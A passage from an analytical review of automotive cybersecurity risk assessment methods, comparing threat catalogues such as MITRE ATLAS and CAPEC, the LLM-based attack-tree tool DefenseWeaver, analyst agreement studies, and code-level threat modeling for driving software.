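The reversal matters because the published formula gives more feasibility points to attacks that need more skill, so an attack that only an expert can manage counts as easier than one a beginner can manage. With the points reversed, the second attack scores 8 instead of 4 and its risk value rises to 3. The method would then not match the standard's example in either case.

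Marques and colleagues attribute the difference in the first case to how they calculate feasibility, and suggest that their lower value may be more realistic. Severity could explain the difference just as well. In the standard's example, a car hits a tree at night after its headlamp goes out, and the impact is rated severe, the highest level. CAPEC rates the typical severity of the Bluetooth attack as high, the second-highest of its five levels. With severity at the highest level, the method would also give a risk value of 4. CAPEC's rating cannot reflect the dark road, and an ATLAS entry has the same limitation with the cyclist at the junction.

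The test covered two attacks and no learned functions, and no independent analysts took part. It shows that software can turn catalogue entries into a risk value, but not that this value is better than one an analyst would assign.

### DefenseWeaver and the case against threat libraries

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* argues that fixed threat libraries are too coarse for individual vehicle components and too hard to keep up to date. It presents DefenseWeaver, a system that generates attack trees with a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 in the tests). The user supplies a threat scenario and a description of the components, including their software versions and connections. The system then prompts the model to propose attacks on each component, join them into a tree and rate their feasibility.

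In two of the tested cars, an attacker trying to disable the door controls could go from the infotainment unit through the gateway to the body control module. The first car's gateway ran an old version of the encryption library OpenSSL with a known flaw. The second had a newer version but exposed a debugging port. DefenseWeaver generated a different attack for each car, whereas a general catalogue would list the same techniques for both until an analyst looked at the configurations.

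For the comparison with people, seven security professionals each drew attack trees for six systems: four vehicle components, a drone and a ship's navigation display. They then scored the trees from 1 to 4, excluding their own.

| Average result | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
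| Fit to the system's configuration | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Time per system | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

DefenseWeaver saves a lot of time, although 0.43 minutes leaves no time for anyone to check the tree. The quality scores are harder to interpret. Reviewers scored novelty by how many attacks they had not expected, whether or not those attacks would work. The top score for detail required concrete examples, such as a known vulnerability's number, which a language model can easily add. The reviewers had also drawn the competing trees, and the paper does not report whether they knew which ones came from DefenseWeaver.

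Penetration tests on four cars provide stronger evidence. The paper reports 11 attack paths as confirmed, although in two of them the testers connected to a debugging port but could not read the protected firmware. The others include a false software update that the vehicle accepted and a relay attack that unlocked its doors. The tests show that the system can help people find working attacks, but not how many it missed or how many the experts would have found with a good catalogue.

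The paper predicts that tools based on threat libraries would miss several of these attacks, but it does not test such a tool on the four cars. DefenseWeaver also depends on a library of its own. Its developers used 116 expert-checked threat scenarios, with more than 1,000 partial attack trees, to train the model and give it examples for its ratings.

For the taxi, DefenseWeaver's main limitation is that the user must supply the threat scenario. Somebody has to think of a sticker that hides a stop sign before DefenseWeaver can work out how an attacker would make one. ATLAS is most useful at that step, so a maker could use it to find the scenario and a language model to draft the attack paths. None of the four vehicle components tested was a perception system, so it is unclear how well the model would handle the sticker.

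### Do analysts agree with one another?

None of these vehicle studies measured whether analysts who start from the same catalogue reach the same ratings. Breier and Hou show that their electromagnetic-pulse attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings and, if the impact is major, any risk value from 1 to 4. They propose rules to reduce this variation but have not yet measured how consistently different analysts apply them.

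*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments, shows how such a measurement can work. One person rated the severity of a set of threats. After two practice examples, eight others from universities and industry rated threats using the same scoring rules. Of their 120 ratings, 111 (92.5%) fell into the same severity band as the original rating.

The raters received prewritten threats and a fixed description of the system, so the result does not show that they would have found the same threats on their own. Raters can also agree on a band while their underlying scores differ. Still, the result suggests that analysts can agree closely when they share detailed scoring rules.

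ATLAS does not provide such rules, and neither do the UC Irvine scores, which are based on two researchers' judgement. Two analysts could therefore cite the same ATLAS technique for the sticker and still rate different attackers.

Breier and Hou also checked their method against ten published attacks on vehicle components, which is one way to test coverage. Seven of the attacks used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked an encryption computation. A list that concentrated on breaking encryption would therefore have missed much of what attackers did. No one appears to have similarly checked ATLAS against published attacks on driving functions.

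### How far do catalogues lag behind research?

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for threats missing from ATLAS. They used a language model to extract attack techniques from a random sample of 300 of the 4,820 research articles they found. Together with incident databases, these articles yielded 93 threats, 26 of them from ATLAS. The threats they report as missing include automated ways to get around a language model's safeguards and the leakage of memorised training data, neither of which matters much for a camera that reads signs. They also list attacks that copy commercial language models, but ATLAS has an entry for copying models, so some of the gaps may be new variants of known techniques. Their copy of ATLAS had 52 techniques, compared with 101 in the July 2026 release, so MITRE may have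 closed other gaps since. The study confirms that researchers describe attacks before the catalogue includes them, but it doesn't measure the delay or show which attacks on vehicles are missing.

### Entry points in the software as built

An analyst with an up-to-date catalogue could still overlook a weakness that appears only in the vehicle's code. In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, a July 2026 article on the PlusAI blog, Ma, a security engineer at the self-driving company, makes this objection to TARAs based on architecture diagrams.

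The article describes a hypothetical driving computer on which any program can send messages to the perception, planning and control software without proving its identity. An attacker who got into one program could forge messages to all three. The diagram would show that the components communicate, but it would not show the missing authentication, a message-reading library that fails to check lengths, or memory that too many programs can write to.

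Ma blames the way companies organise the work. The security team often receives design documents and has to produce a TARA without access to the code. The analysis looks complete because it covers every component in the documents. Ma recommends that engineers map what the running software exposes and try to attack it before they finish the threat model. Ma also recommends fitting the findings to ISO/SAE 21434 afterwards, so that the standard's process does not limit what engineers look for.

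The argument is plausible, and the two gateways in the DefenseWeaver tests support it, since their weaknesses lay in a software version and a debugging port. However, the article contains no data, not even a count to support its claim that what engineers find in the code "will invalidate half of the initial assumptions". PlusAI also sells driving software, so it has an interest in presenting its security work as deeper than the standard requires.

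The usual reply is that a catalogue is a starting list, not proof that the analysis is complete. On this view, an analyst who has gone through ATLAS can say which known attacks the team considered, but can't rule out others. The missing authentication would then be a reason to inspect the code as well as use the catalogue. The reply fails if a manufacturer presents a finished checklist to the approval authority as proof that it has found every relevant threat.

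Reading the code can also miss weaknesses. An engineer could check every line of the taxi's software and find no error that explains why a sticker keeps the taxi from detecting a stop sign, because the weakness lies in the network's learned parameters. Ma makes a similar point about false satellite signals, which can send a vehicle off course while every component works as designed. A catalogue entry may be what prompts the team to test for such attacks.
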